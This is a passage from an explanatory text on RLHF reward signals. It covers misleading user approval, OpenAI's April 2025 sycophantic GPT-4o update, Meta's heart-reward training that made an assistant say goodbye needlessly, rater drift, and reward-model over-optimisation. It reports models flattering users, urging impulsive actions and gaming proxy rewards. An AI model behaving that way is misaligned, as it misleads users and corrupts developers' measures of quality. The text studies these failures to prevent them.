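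The first night is better evidence, because the runs had not yet diverged. Of 20 runs that used some version of the reaction reader, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never learned from anything. The comparison mixes different versions of the reader and different simulated users, but the collapses are hard to explain without the learning from failed attempts.

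The study is a single-author preprint, dated November 2026, on models far smaller than those used in commercial assistants. All of its users were simulated, and Kongsilp chose how often the shoppers gave up politely, so the collapse rate is weak evidence about real users. Unlike the other judges, the oracle had no retries or preference pairs, which may explain some of its advantage.

The nightly supervised training also differs from a policy gradient because it has no baseline and makes every accepted attempt more likely. The runs with a reaction reader accepted at most six attempts on the first night, so one failure could dominate the update. In a policy-gradient step on thousands of scores, rare misreadings would have less effect. If customers thanked the agent equally for every reply to a prompt, the advantages would be zero and the thanks would have no effect. But if they really approved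 of 30% of failures and 6% of successes, as in the airline conversations, the average gradient would favour failure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known case of approval misleading a developer, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

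The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can favour agreeable replies. In its early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down.

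Changes that look harmless one at a time can have this effect together. In an invented example, the main signal scores a frank reply 0.25 above a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the comparison 0.1 towards flattery. Any one change leaves the frank reply ahead by 0.15, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.05, and training starts to favour it. The numbers are invented because OpenAI published neither the weights of its signals nor a test with the thumbs data removed. Its account supports the claim that the ratings probably contributed to the problem, but not that they alone caused it.

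The review before release also relied partly on approval. OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the users' response. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. If users like flattery, a trial that measures what they like will favour a model that the thumbs-up reward has taught to flatter.

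OpenAI said in a shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help when a user comes to regret a flattering answer, but it would not help when the user never finds out that the advice was bad.

### Training a model to earn hearts

Meta published a more controlled test of user reactions as a reward in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained the Meta AI assistant to earn more "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to replies. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant 8 to 14 days later. This correlation does not show that persuading someone to leave a heart would bring them back.

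Only about one reply in 1,000 receives a heart. Han and colleagues collected a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to predict whether a reply would get one. They combined its output with helpfulness and safety rewards, both based on annotators' judgements, and trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight of the heart reward. For each prompt, they sampled four replies and trained on the one they selected, with a KL penalty. They then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

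| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score from the heart model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Mean helpfulness reward | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

As intended, the training led users to give more hearts, especially in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The replies also became more cheerful without getting longer. But the 28% gain amounts to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, and the smaller gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 19%.

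The assistant also learned to say goodbye more often. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. With the smaller weight, "bye" became almost three times as common, and in one example the assistant said goodbye to a user who had just greeted it. With the larger weight, it sometimes kept saying goodbye turn after turn when a message made no sense. Han and colleagues did not see this with the smaller weight. Both versions ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question. Some of those questions were probably filler, but others invited an unhappy user to say what was wrong.

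Errors in the reward model cannot explain all of this, because the heart model predicted more hearts and real users did give more. When a learned reward is over-optimised, the prediction rises while the real quantity falls. The heart itself was a poor measure of a good reply, because it partly reflected when people tend to leave hearts. The heart model was also bad at telling factual replies from false ones.

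Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one. Those percentages mean little, because the reward has no natural zero. The drops in reward, 0.07 and 0.25, are more informative. If they were the same for every prompt, they would imply that annotators prefer the original assistant in about 52% and 56% of comparisons.

### Two usable signals out of five

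Nie and colleagues, working on Meta's AI characters, trained separate models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, leave a heart, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down or write explicit feedback. Only the predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up performed consistently enough for the team to use in selecting examples for fine-tuning. The team therefore did not use hearts, the signal that Han and colleagues had chosen for the assistant.

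Even the two signals that remained were not the main reward. Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy despite extensive filtering, whereas they could control the quality and mix of annotators' preferences. They write that how to use user signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open question.

A signal can also predict behaviour reliably and still reward the wrong thing. If Ines gets the right message at once, she leaves to send it, but if the draft is confusing, she keeps typing. A reward for continuing therefore encourages the model to drag conversations out, whereas a reward for hearts encourages it to end them too early.

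### What the remedies cost

Developers can ignore unclear reactions, show teachers the outcome, or reward verifiable results. These measures address different causes of misleading approval, and developers can combine them.

| Remedy | Politeness | Unseen failure | Liking to be agreed with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore unclear reactions | Helps | No help | No help | Few examples remain |
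| Show teachers the outcome | Helps if the teacher bears the consequences | Helps | Helps if the outcome is concrete | Delay, tracking and outside influences |
| Reward verified results | Helps | Helps | Helps with facts only | Building and maintaining the checks |

Ignoring unclear reactions is the easiest method to set up, but it discards most of the data. It also changes which users the model learns from, because blunt people give clearer verdicts than polite ones. Kongsilp's results suggest using this method where users can check the result themselves, and abstaining most readily early on, when there are few lessons and each has more influence.

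A developer who uses outcomes has to wait for them. A week after Ines sends her message, the developer could ask whether the boiler works, but the answer also depends on the landlord and on whether a plumber was free. If a better message raised the chance of a repair from 50% to 60%, the developer would need about 390 outcomes per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By then the policy may have changed, and the scored replies would no longer represent what it writes.

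Code completion provides outcomes much faster. Dong and colleagues deliberately ignored thumbs ratings and used the code programmers kept. Their software tracks the gap between the code before and after the cursor, and records what fills it once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code. They argue that programmers are responsible for the final result and so correct bad suggestions instead of politely accepting them. The method requires continuous logging of people's work and a lot of filtering. Dong and colleagues also go too far in calling the saved code "irrefutable ground truth", since programmers sometimes save bugs. And few chatbot users edit the model's answer into a finished product that the developer can inspect.

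Kongsilp proposes a similar approach for shopping, where the model would learn from purchases, returns and repeated requests. A conversation in which the user politely gives up would count as no purchase. Every interaction would provide a signal, and the signal would capture some failures that the user notices only later, but the approach is untested.

A developer can check each claim in a factual reply. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained a customer-support agent on past replies from human operators at T-Tech. A correct reply could still be a bad example, because operators can consult records that the agent cannot. A language model split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims and checked them against the agent's documents and customer records. It fully verified 74.8% of the claims, but only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved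 claims.

The team then trained the agent with GRPO. Leaving out a bonus for looking things up and penalties for breaking rules, the reward is

p(0.3 + 0.7c)

where p is the share of the agent's claims that the evidence it retrieved supports, and c is roughly the share of the operator's verified claims that the agent's reply covers. A fully supported reply that covers none of the operator's points gets 0.3, and one that covers all of them gets 1. A reply that covers everything but supports only half of its own claims gets 0.5.

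Checking the agent's own claims mattered a great deal. In an earlier comparison, Stoianov and colleagues rewarded only coverage of verified operator claims. The agent addressed what the customer wanted in 86.8% of cases, but an automatic judge flagged 76.7% of its text answers for unsupported statements or broken rules. The final version had 8.6% of its answers flagged, compared with 13.6% for an agent trained by imitation. However, it addressed what the customer wanted in 71.5% of cases, compared with 80.4% for the imitation-trained agent.

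The same project shows that judging replies by how good they look can be misleading. Stoianov and colleagues trained another version to match the content and presentation of operators' answers. In automatic comparisons on those criteria, it beat the final version in 74.2% of the cases that were not ties. With real customers, however, it closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for the final version. Because a closed conversation is not necessarily a solved problem, the team also measured the share of customers who came back within 48 hours. In a later test, this share fell from 34.1% with the company's old bot to 28.9% with the final version.

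To achieve this, the company had to revise its documentation, give the agent access to customer records and pay specialists to review conversations. Training on verified results can also become unbalanced, as the fall in Kongsilp's oracle runs on τ²-bench shows. A developer may have to adjust the mix of tasks so that those the model already does well don't dominate training.

Checking claims does little to prevent flattery in personal advice. A reply can contain nothing false and still encourage someone to act on a bad impulse, and the developer may not be able to observe the outcome. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings look good. That means paying for more hands-on testing, and sometimes holding back a model that users say they prefer because a few testers think something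 is wrong.

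## How the reward shifts between rounds

The reward can change meaning between rounds, even if the teachers' scores it is based on track quality well in one round. *Drift in standards* occurs when teachers start giving the same reply a different score. *Distribution shift* occurs when teachers judge as before, but the policy now writes replies unlike those in the reward model's training data, so the reward model predicts the teachers' judgements less accurately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the two problems separately and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for drift, and fresh data and adversarial prompts for distribution shift.

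Distribution shift and drift in teachers' standards can both make a reward model disagree with the latest labels. After distribution shift, the old labels are still correct, and the developer only needs to add new ones. After drift, some old labels are wrong by the current standard, and keeping them trains the policy toward what teachers used to want. A developer who uses direct scoring has no reward model to go out of date and only has to worry about drift.

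### Scoring relative to the current policy

Teachers' standards can change simply because the model has improved. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two episodes, the bad dog walked straight through the forbidden squares, the alright dog took a detour around them, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third, every dog took the detour.

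Participants responded to each step with a slider whose labels ranged from treats (coded as 50) to a mild electric shock (−50). The first step of the third episode was the same for everyone, but its average score was +9.8 from people who had been training a bad dog, −18.3 from those with an alright dog and −10.8 from those with a good one. The last two averages did not differ significantly. Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as learning goes on, which could be a response to progress or to tiredness. Tiredness cannot easily explain this result, because all three groups had already completed two episodes.

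MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that people's feedback resembles an advantage. In dialogue, the corresponding formula is

f_t(x, y) = q(x, y) − V_t(x)

where q is the quality of reply y to prompt x, and V_t is the average quality of the replies that the policy gives to that prompt in round t. As the policy improves, V_t rises and the feedback for the same reply falls. A mediocre reply can earn praise at first and criticism later.

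The dog experiment only partly fits this formula. A dog that always takes the detour should score about zero for taking it again, but the average was −18.3. Participants knew that a shorter route existed and may have compared the dog's choice with that route as well as with its past behaviour. The slider also encouraged people to train the dog, whereas an annotator applying written guidelines may keep a steadier standard.

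COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, uses the feedback as the advantage in the policy gradient. They compared it with TAMER, an older method that treats each score as an example of a fixed reward. In one test, the trainer taught a robot to stay still near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, then taught it to move towards a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. Under TAMER, the robot then moved forward, because one reward was less than the earlier total and so lowered the estimated value of staying. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes an action more likely. The comparison was informal and the trainer was one of the researchers, but it shows how praise can discourage good behaviour when an algorithm treats the meaning of scores as fixed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning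 from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to deep neural networks.

COACH needs feedback on the current policy. An old score measures a reply against an earlier policy, so replaying it can reinforce behaviour that the teacher would now discourage.

### Pooling scores from different rounds

Suppose teachers score replies to Ines out of 10, where 6 means about as good as they expect. In round one, the policy writes reply L, a full page of legal language, half the time and reply C, which is friendly but too long, the other half. By round three, it has stopped writing L and writes C and the short, friendly reply A equally often. By the round-one standard, L is worth 4, C 8 and A 10, so the average quality has risen from 6 to 9. Teachers have raised their expectations by the same 3 points.

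| Reply | Score in round one | Score in round three |
|---|---|---|
| L: a page of legal language | 4 | Not written |
| C: friendly, too long | 8 | 5 |
| A: short, friendly | Not written | 7 |

The 3-point drop for C is invented, but its size is plausible. The gap between the bad-dog and alright-dog groups was 28 points on a 100-point scale, or about 2.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

The average score is 6 in both rounds, so a chart of average scores would show no progress. The updates are still correct if the developer uses only fresh scores. C's advantage is +2 in round one, when the alternative is a page of legal language, and −1 in round three, when the alternative is A.

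When teachers' expectations rise between rounds, pooling their scores biases the reward towards the habits of older policies. If half of C's scores come from each round, C averages 6.5, and a reward model fitted to the pooled scores puts A only half a point ahead instead of 2 points. With a KL penalty of strength 1 and a reference model that chooses A and C equally often, the policy would write A 62% of the time instead of 88%. If more than two thirds of C's scores come from round one, C gets the higher average and the policy learns to prefer it. This becomes more likely as the policy improves, because it writes C less often and so C receives fewer of the newer, lower scores.

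Subtracting each round's average would not help, since both averages are 6. The developer needs at least one reply that teachers scored in both rounds. C's score fell from 8 to 5, so the shift is 3 points, and adding 3 to the round-three scores brings A back to 10.

Preference pairs collected within one round avoid the problem because V_t is the same for both replies and cancels, just as a teacher's personal harshness does. If a teacher in round one prefers C to L and a teacher in round three prefers A to C, a reward model can safely learn from both pairs and conclude that A is better than L, although no teacher compared them. The developer must not create pairs by comparing a score from round one with a score from round three, which would make C beat A by 8 to 7. But a teacher can compare an old reply and a new one side by side, because the same standard applies to both.

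Comparing replies in pairs does not protect against a change in what teachers value. If teachers become stricter only about length, they may prefer a short reply that they used to reject. Bai and colleagues may have seen something similar when crowdworkers compared pairs of models and the gaps between the models were smaller than in an earlier experiment. They mainly point to a change in how they sampled replies, but also mention that the workers might have been different people, or might have changed their expectations after talking mostly to better models. A uniform rise in expectations would cancel within each pair, so if changed expectations did contribute, the change must have affected more than how harshly the workers judged.

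### Tiredness, staff changes and new instructions

Direct evidence of tiredness comes mostly from simpler tasks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowdworkers each labelled 200 small images in sequence. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but some workers' accuracy changed considerably within a session. One worker improved over the first images, was nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. This worker was chosen as a clear example of drift, so the case does not show how common the pattern is. The images also have right answers, unlike a comparison of two letters to a landlord, where a tired teacher might become less careful, less patient with long replies, or both.

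Carelessness adds random error, which averages out, but impatience with long replies pushes every tired teacher's labels in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate how much a shared shift like this could change a policy. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer replies that immediately validate the user. In their example, a fifth of the labels come from raters in that state, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating reply as a result. If the two replies would otherwise tie, the validating one wins 53% of comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.12 in its favour. With a KL penalty of 0.1, a policy that would otherwise choose the two replies equally often validates 77% of the time.

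More labels of the same kind would not remove this bias, and they may add little information, because the scores of people who share a workplace and a schedule can shift together. In a hypothetical example, a thousand raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the strain has been documented mainly in content moderation and that direct evidence about people who rank replies is limited.

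Changes of staff are easier to document, but their effects are not. Early in Bai and colleagues' project, about 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of the data, so a few departures could have changed the overall standard. The team did not keep the group fixed and expected the workers' quality to have improved over time, so some of the apparent benefit of later rounds may have come from better workers. *Llama 2* (2023), which describes an earlier family of Meta's chat models, reports that example answers written by annotators from different companies could lead to markedly different model performance. The finding does not cover annotators' choices between replies.

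A developer can also change the standard deliberately. When version 12 of Meta's character model used too many emojis, Nie and colleagues revised the annotation guidelines and the mix of data for versions 13 to 15, and emoji use fell. Labels from before such a revision can contradict the new standard even if every annotator followed the old guidelines. The team also changed some of its questions to annotators as it added features and found new faults.

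Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for these effects in the labels. Drift within a session would suggest tiredness or repeated exposure to upsetting material, while a sudden change on the date of a new rubric, model version or company policy would suggest an operational cause. But a new model version also changes the replies, so a jump on its release date could come from drift in standards or from the different replies.

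### Reward models that fall behind the policy

Nie and colleagues published the best record of a reward model going out of date. They collected labels in batches between September and December 2024 and trained a new reward model after each batch on all the data so far. Each cell in the table shows how often a model agreed with annotators' choices, first for static chats and then for interactive ones.

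| Latest data in training | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% / 60.8% | 57.2% / 50.3% | 55.8% / 50.0% | 57.5% / 51.3% |
| 18 October | 71.5% / 63.4% | 72.1% / 64.4% | 55.7% / 51.0% | 55.5% / 52.1% |
| 18 November | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | 72.5% / 62.8% | 61.9% / 54.6% |
| 29 December | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 66.9% |

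The November model agreed with annotators on 72.5% of static pairs from its own batch but only 61.9% from the December batch. On interactive pairs from December, agreement was 54.6%, little better than guessing. Retraining with the December data raised the two December figures to 74.2% and 66.9%. Accuracy on the three older batches fell by at most 0.8 points and rose by as much as 2.9.

Nie and colleagues attribute the stable accuracy on old batches to changing the annotation guidelines as little as possible. If annotators had started rewarding different things, the new labels would contradict the old ones, and a model trained on both should get worse at predicting the old ones. The stable accuracy is evidence against a large contradiction of that kind. The emoji revision does not necessarily conflict with this, since the last batch in the table may predate it.

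However, constant guidelines are only one possible explanation. The old data stayed in the training set, which would help preserve accuracy on old batches even if the standard changed. The reward model also reads the conversation history, so it could learn one standard for conversations that look like September's and another for those that look like December's, without any visible conflict. And a revision to the guidelines that affected only a small share of pairs, such as those that differ in emojis, would hardly change the average.

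The September model's accuracy on static chats fell by 15 points within a month and then stayed between 55.8% and 57.5%. If either the policy or the annotators had moved steadily in one direction, the model should have done worse on each later batch. The drop seems more likely to come from features specific to each batch. These might include the characters that were popular at the time, the pool of models that wrote the alternative replies, the particular annotators or the questions they answered. If the training and test pairs within a batch shared such features, a retrained model would do better on its own batch partly because it had learned them.

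Nie and colleagues infer that each batch captures "relatively distinct preference patterns" because new data barely improved accuracy on old batches. This is weak evidence, because even doubling the data raised accuracy only slightly in Stiennon and colleagues' experiments. Three further batches raised accuracy on the September batch by 1.7 points for static chats and 3.6 for interactive ones, roughly what one would expect from more data of any kind. The sudden drop in accuracy on each new batch is better evidence that the batches differ, but one cannot tell from the table whether the replies or the annotators' standards caused it, because both could change at once.

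### Weekly retraining in 2022 and 2023

Regular retraining began as a response to distribution shift. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less reliable on high-scoring replies, partly because the training data contained few of them. To collect more, they ran weekly rounds, each time training new reward models and policies on a mix of old and new comparisons. Because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's replies less varied, they also gave the crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

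To check that the improvement did not come only from having more data, they trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons of replies from the original model. The other used equal parts of that data, comparisons of the best of several sampled replies, and comparisons from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This supports collecting judgements of better replies, but it does not isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, which supplied only a third of the second policy's data.

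The final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons from the original model, 70% on those that used the best of several replies and 67% on those from the weekly rounds. It had trained on all three kinds, so outdated training data alone does not explain the decline. Bai and colleagues attribute it to good replies being harder to tell apart. Accuracy can therefore fall because the policy has improved and its replies have become closer in quality.

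Meta followed a similar schedule for Llama 2, collecting more than a million comparisons in weekly batches. According to *Llama 2*, a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" when the policy changes, so Meta gathered comparisons from the latest model before each round of tuning. It kept all its own helpfulness data in the training set and held back 1,000 examples from every batch for testing.

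The team was less careful with the policy's own training examples. Up to the third version, it trained each policy only on the best replies sampled from the version before. The third version was better overall but worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems, so discarding old data can make a policy lose a skill that the latest round doesn't exercise. The team then brought back the best replies from all earlier versions and says this fixed the problem, but gives no figures.

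### What to do with old comparisons

A developer can weight all comparisons equally, give recent ones more weight, or discard those from before the latest round. Whether to retrain the reward model from its initial checkpoint is a separate decision. Bai and colleagues trained new models each round but still used the old comparisons.

To see the trade-off, suppose that in each of the first five rounds, 80% of labels favour a reply with emojis over the same reply without them. The developer then revises the guidelines, and from round six only 20% do. If every round supplies the same number of labels, the share favouring emojis in the reward model's training data changes as follows.

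| Treatment of old data | After one new round | After two | After five | Information after five, in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything equally | 70% | 63% | 50% | 10 |
| Halve the weight every round | 50% | 35% | 22% | 3 |
| Latest round only | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1 |

If all rounds have equal weight, the reward model keeps rewarding emojis for four rounds after the developer tells annotators to stop favoring them. If each round has half the weight of the next, the model becomes indifferent to emojis after one round and prefers responses without them after two, but the weighted data carries only as much information as three full rounds of labels. Training on the latest round alone lets the model adapt immediately but discards nine tenths of the data.

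If only the replies have changed, the old labels are still correct, and weighting them equally with new ones provides more information and requires only extra computing time. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports simulations in which keeping all comparisons worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample from every round. But a fixed model stood in for the human labellers, so the labelling standard could not drift and make the old labels wrong.

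A developer who knows what changed can correct only the affected data. After the emoji revision, they would only need to relabel or remove the old pairs that differ noticeably in emojis. Recency weights are more useful when standards have drifted for unknown reasons. The developer could choose these weights by testing the reward model on recent labels held back from training, while also checking that it still handles older kinds of request.

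### Rescoring the same replies every round

Nie and colleagues' table shows how well an older reward model predicts new annotators' judgements of new replies. To distinguish drift in standards from distribution shift, a developer also needs new judgements of old replies. Because the old replies have not changed, a consistent change in how teachers judge them must come from the teachers, their instructions or their working conditions.

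1. In round one, set aside about 400 pairs of replies, ranging from poor to excellent, and never train on them. Have teachers choose between the replies in each pair and also score each reply separately.
2. In every later round, hide these pairs among the teachers' ordinary work, in random order, with the same conversation history and the instructions then in force. Repeat some pairs within the round to measure ordinary inconsistency.
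3. Keep a copy of the round-one reward model unchanged. Compare its predictions with the latest labels on the old pairs, and on a similar number of new pairs from the current policy.

Suppose this reward model agreed with 72% of teachers' choices on the old pairs in round one. The results in a later round might look like this.

| Old pairs, latest labels | New pairs, latest labels | Likely cause | Response |
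|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 72% | No important change | Keep the reward model |
| 72% | 57% | Distribution shift, or closer choices | Add new labels and keep the old ones |
| 60% | 60% | Drift in standards | Relabel or give less weight to affected old pairs |
| 60% | 52% | Both kinds of shift | Do both |

With 400 pairs, chance can move each figure about four points up or down, so the test would easily detect a drop like the one at Meta but could miss a small change. To check whether the new pairs are just closer in quality, the developer can have two teachers judge each one. If the teachers agree much less often than on the old pairs, the reward model's lower accuracy does not necessarily mean that it is out of date.

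The developer should also compare the new labels with the original ones pair by pair, because changes in opposite directions can leave the overall accuracy the same. Some labels will change anyway, since people do not always repeat their choices. A pattern in the changes is a warning sign, for example if most of the changed labels now favour the shorter reply.

Scoring old replies again one at a time can show whether teachers have become harsher or more lenient, which comparing replies in pairs cannot. If almost every old reply scores about 3 points lower than before, the developer can add 3 to the new scores before comparing them with old ones. If long replies lose 4 points and short ones lose none, no single correction will work, and the developer should treat the old scores for long replies as out of date.

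Once drift is visible, comparing subsets of the rescoring results can help find its source. If teachers who have stayed since round one repeat their old judgements while newcomers judge differently, the cause is probably the change of staff. If the long-serving teachers have shifted too, the developer can give half of them the old instructions for one session. A difference between the halves suggests that the revised instructions caused the drift, while the same shift in both suggests changed expectations or working conditions. Because the hidden pairs appear in random order, comparing early and late answers in a session also tests for tiredness.

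The fixed set also helps check new reward models. Each reward model has its own arbitrary zero, so Bai and colleagues shifted the scores of different models to have the same average on a common test set. The Llama 2 team had three people rate each of a set of replies from 1 to 7 and found that higher rewards generally went with higher ratings. Repeating that comparison every round, with ratings corrected for any change in how harshly people rate, would show whether a given reward still corresponds to the same quality.

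Eventually the old replies will all look poor, and teachers will give most of them the lowest scores, which hides any further rise in standards. The developer should therefore add some recent replies to the set each round and keep enough earlier ones to link the rounds. At a minute per pair, one person could judge 400 pairs in nearly seven hours, but several teachers should share the work so that one person's bad week is not mistaken for a change in everyone's standard.

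## Over-optimisation of a learned reward

Even if teachers' standards never change, training can make a reward model misleading within a single round. Each update makes replies with a high learned reward more probable, including some that the reward model overrates. *Over-optimisation* begins when further training raises the learned reward but lowers the quality of the replies. This breaks the stability assumption, because a given reward goes to worse replies than it did earlier. A developer can easily miss it, since the software computes the learned reward for every reply, but checking quality takes people's time.

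### Why a high reward attracts errors

Suppose a reply's learned reward r is its quality q plus an error e, where q and e are independent, normally distributed and average zero. Among replies with learned reward r, the average quality is then

E[q | r] = r × Var(q) / [Var(q) + Var(e)]

as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If quality and error vary equally, only half of a high reward reflects quality. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, a developer who samples four replies and keeps the top one gets an average reward of 1.46 but an average quality of 0.73. With 100 replies, the averages are 3.55 and 1.77. A wider choice increases the overrating, but quality still rises.

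Independent errors therefore make the reward model overestimate quality, but they don't explain why quality would fall. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the policy changes. A reward model might learn from replies of 50 to 200 words that longer ones are better, then apply the same rule to replies of 2,000 words. Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw trained policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

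According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), giving a reply the wrong reward usually does little harm if that reward is below the policy's average at the start of training, because training rarely makes the reply more probable. For example, if the reward model scores the threat to Ines's landlord even lower than teachers would, the policy still learns to avoid it. The main exceptions are replies that closely resemble high-scoring ones, and excellent replies that the reward model scores too low.

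The harm also depends on how common the overrated reply was before training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this exactly for a toy policy with five possible outputs and an average true reward that starts at 0.31. When the reward model overrates two rare, bad outputs, training first raises the true reward to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 as those outputs come to dominate. When the largest error is on an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start.

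A limit on the KL distance offers little protection in the second case. If a reply has probability p under the reference model, a policy that always writes that reply has a KL distance of log(1/p). This distance is 6.9 for a reply with probability 0.001, but only 0.7 for one with probability 0.5.

### The curve from 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to measure the rise and fall of quality in detail. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model from OpenAI as a simulated teacher and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they fitted smaller reward models to most of them. They then trained policies from the GPT-3 family on the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold reward.

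With reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL distance from the initial policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The initial policy has a reward of zero. Setting the slope, α − β log d − β, to zero gives the peak:

d = exp(α/β − 1)

The gold reward there is βd. As an example, take α = 1 and β = 0.4, which are invented values.

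| d | KL distance | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The learned reward rises throughout, roughly in proportion to d. Stopping early sacrifices little of the gain in this example, since a policy at a KL distance of 4 already has about four fifths of the best possible gain. Training too long can leave the policy worse than it was at the start.

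The peak is very sensitive to β. If β falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak moves from a KL distance of 20 to 106. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β and almost the same α, so a KL distance that is safe for one reward model could be far too large or needlessly small for another.

More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave much better results, while training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the study found no explicit law for the amount of data, so a developer cannot use it to calculate how many labels would delay the peak by a given amount.

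Larger policies started out better and gained less from training, but their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance as that of smaller ones. But the study compared only two policy sizes, both small by today's standards, and warned that the curve might not hold for a model capable of deliberately manipulating its reward.

Methods that skip the reward model can over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for the rise and fall than for the exact formula.

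### Four rounds with a simulated teacher

If over-optimisation comes from training too long on one reward model, refitting it between shorter rounds of training should help. Gao, Schulman and Hilton extended their formula to k rounds, each covering an equal share of the distance d:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With the invented values above, one round at d = 8 earns 1.35, while four rounds of d = 2 each earn 5.78 in total. That total is exactly four times the gain from one round at d = 2, because the formula assumes that every round works as well as the first. They did not test this assumption.

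Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a small policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 million. A reward model about 100 times larger replaced the human teachers. In each round, it compared pairs of the latest policy's replies to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then fitted a new reward model and trained the policy for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran most versions of the experiment eight times.

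| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The latest round's, an equal sample from every round, or all of them | All of them worked best |
| Which reward to use | The latest reward model's, the average or lowest score from all rounds' models, or the score from one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
| Where to start the policy | The base policy, the last trained policy, or a blend of the last round's starting and final policies | The base policy was safest |

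Over-optimisation became less severe from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward dropped below zero once the KL distance passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the base kept a positive gold reward even at large distances, and the learned reward tracked the gold reward more closely. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained with every method.

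Keeping all the comparisons gives the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first, so that result alone does not show that new rounds are better than a larger first round. But the version trained only on the latest comparisons had the same amount of data in every round and still did much better in the fourth than in the first. Comparing the current policy's replies therefore seems to help even without more data.

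Restarting was safest because it discarded any faulty behaviour the policy had learned. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last trained policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then, its replies had also become less varied, which gave the update less information. The blended policies improved steadily on average, but not in the runs that had over-optimised badly.

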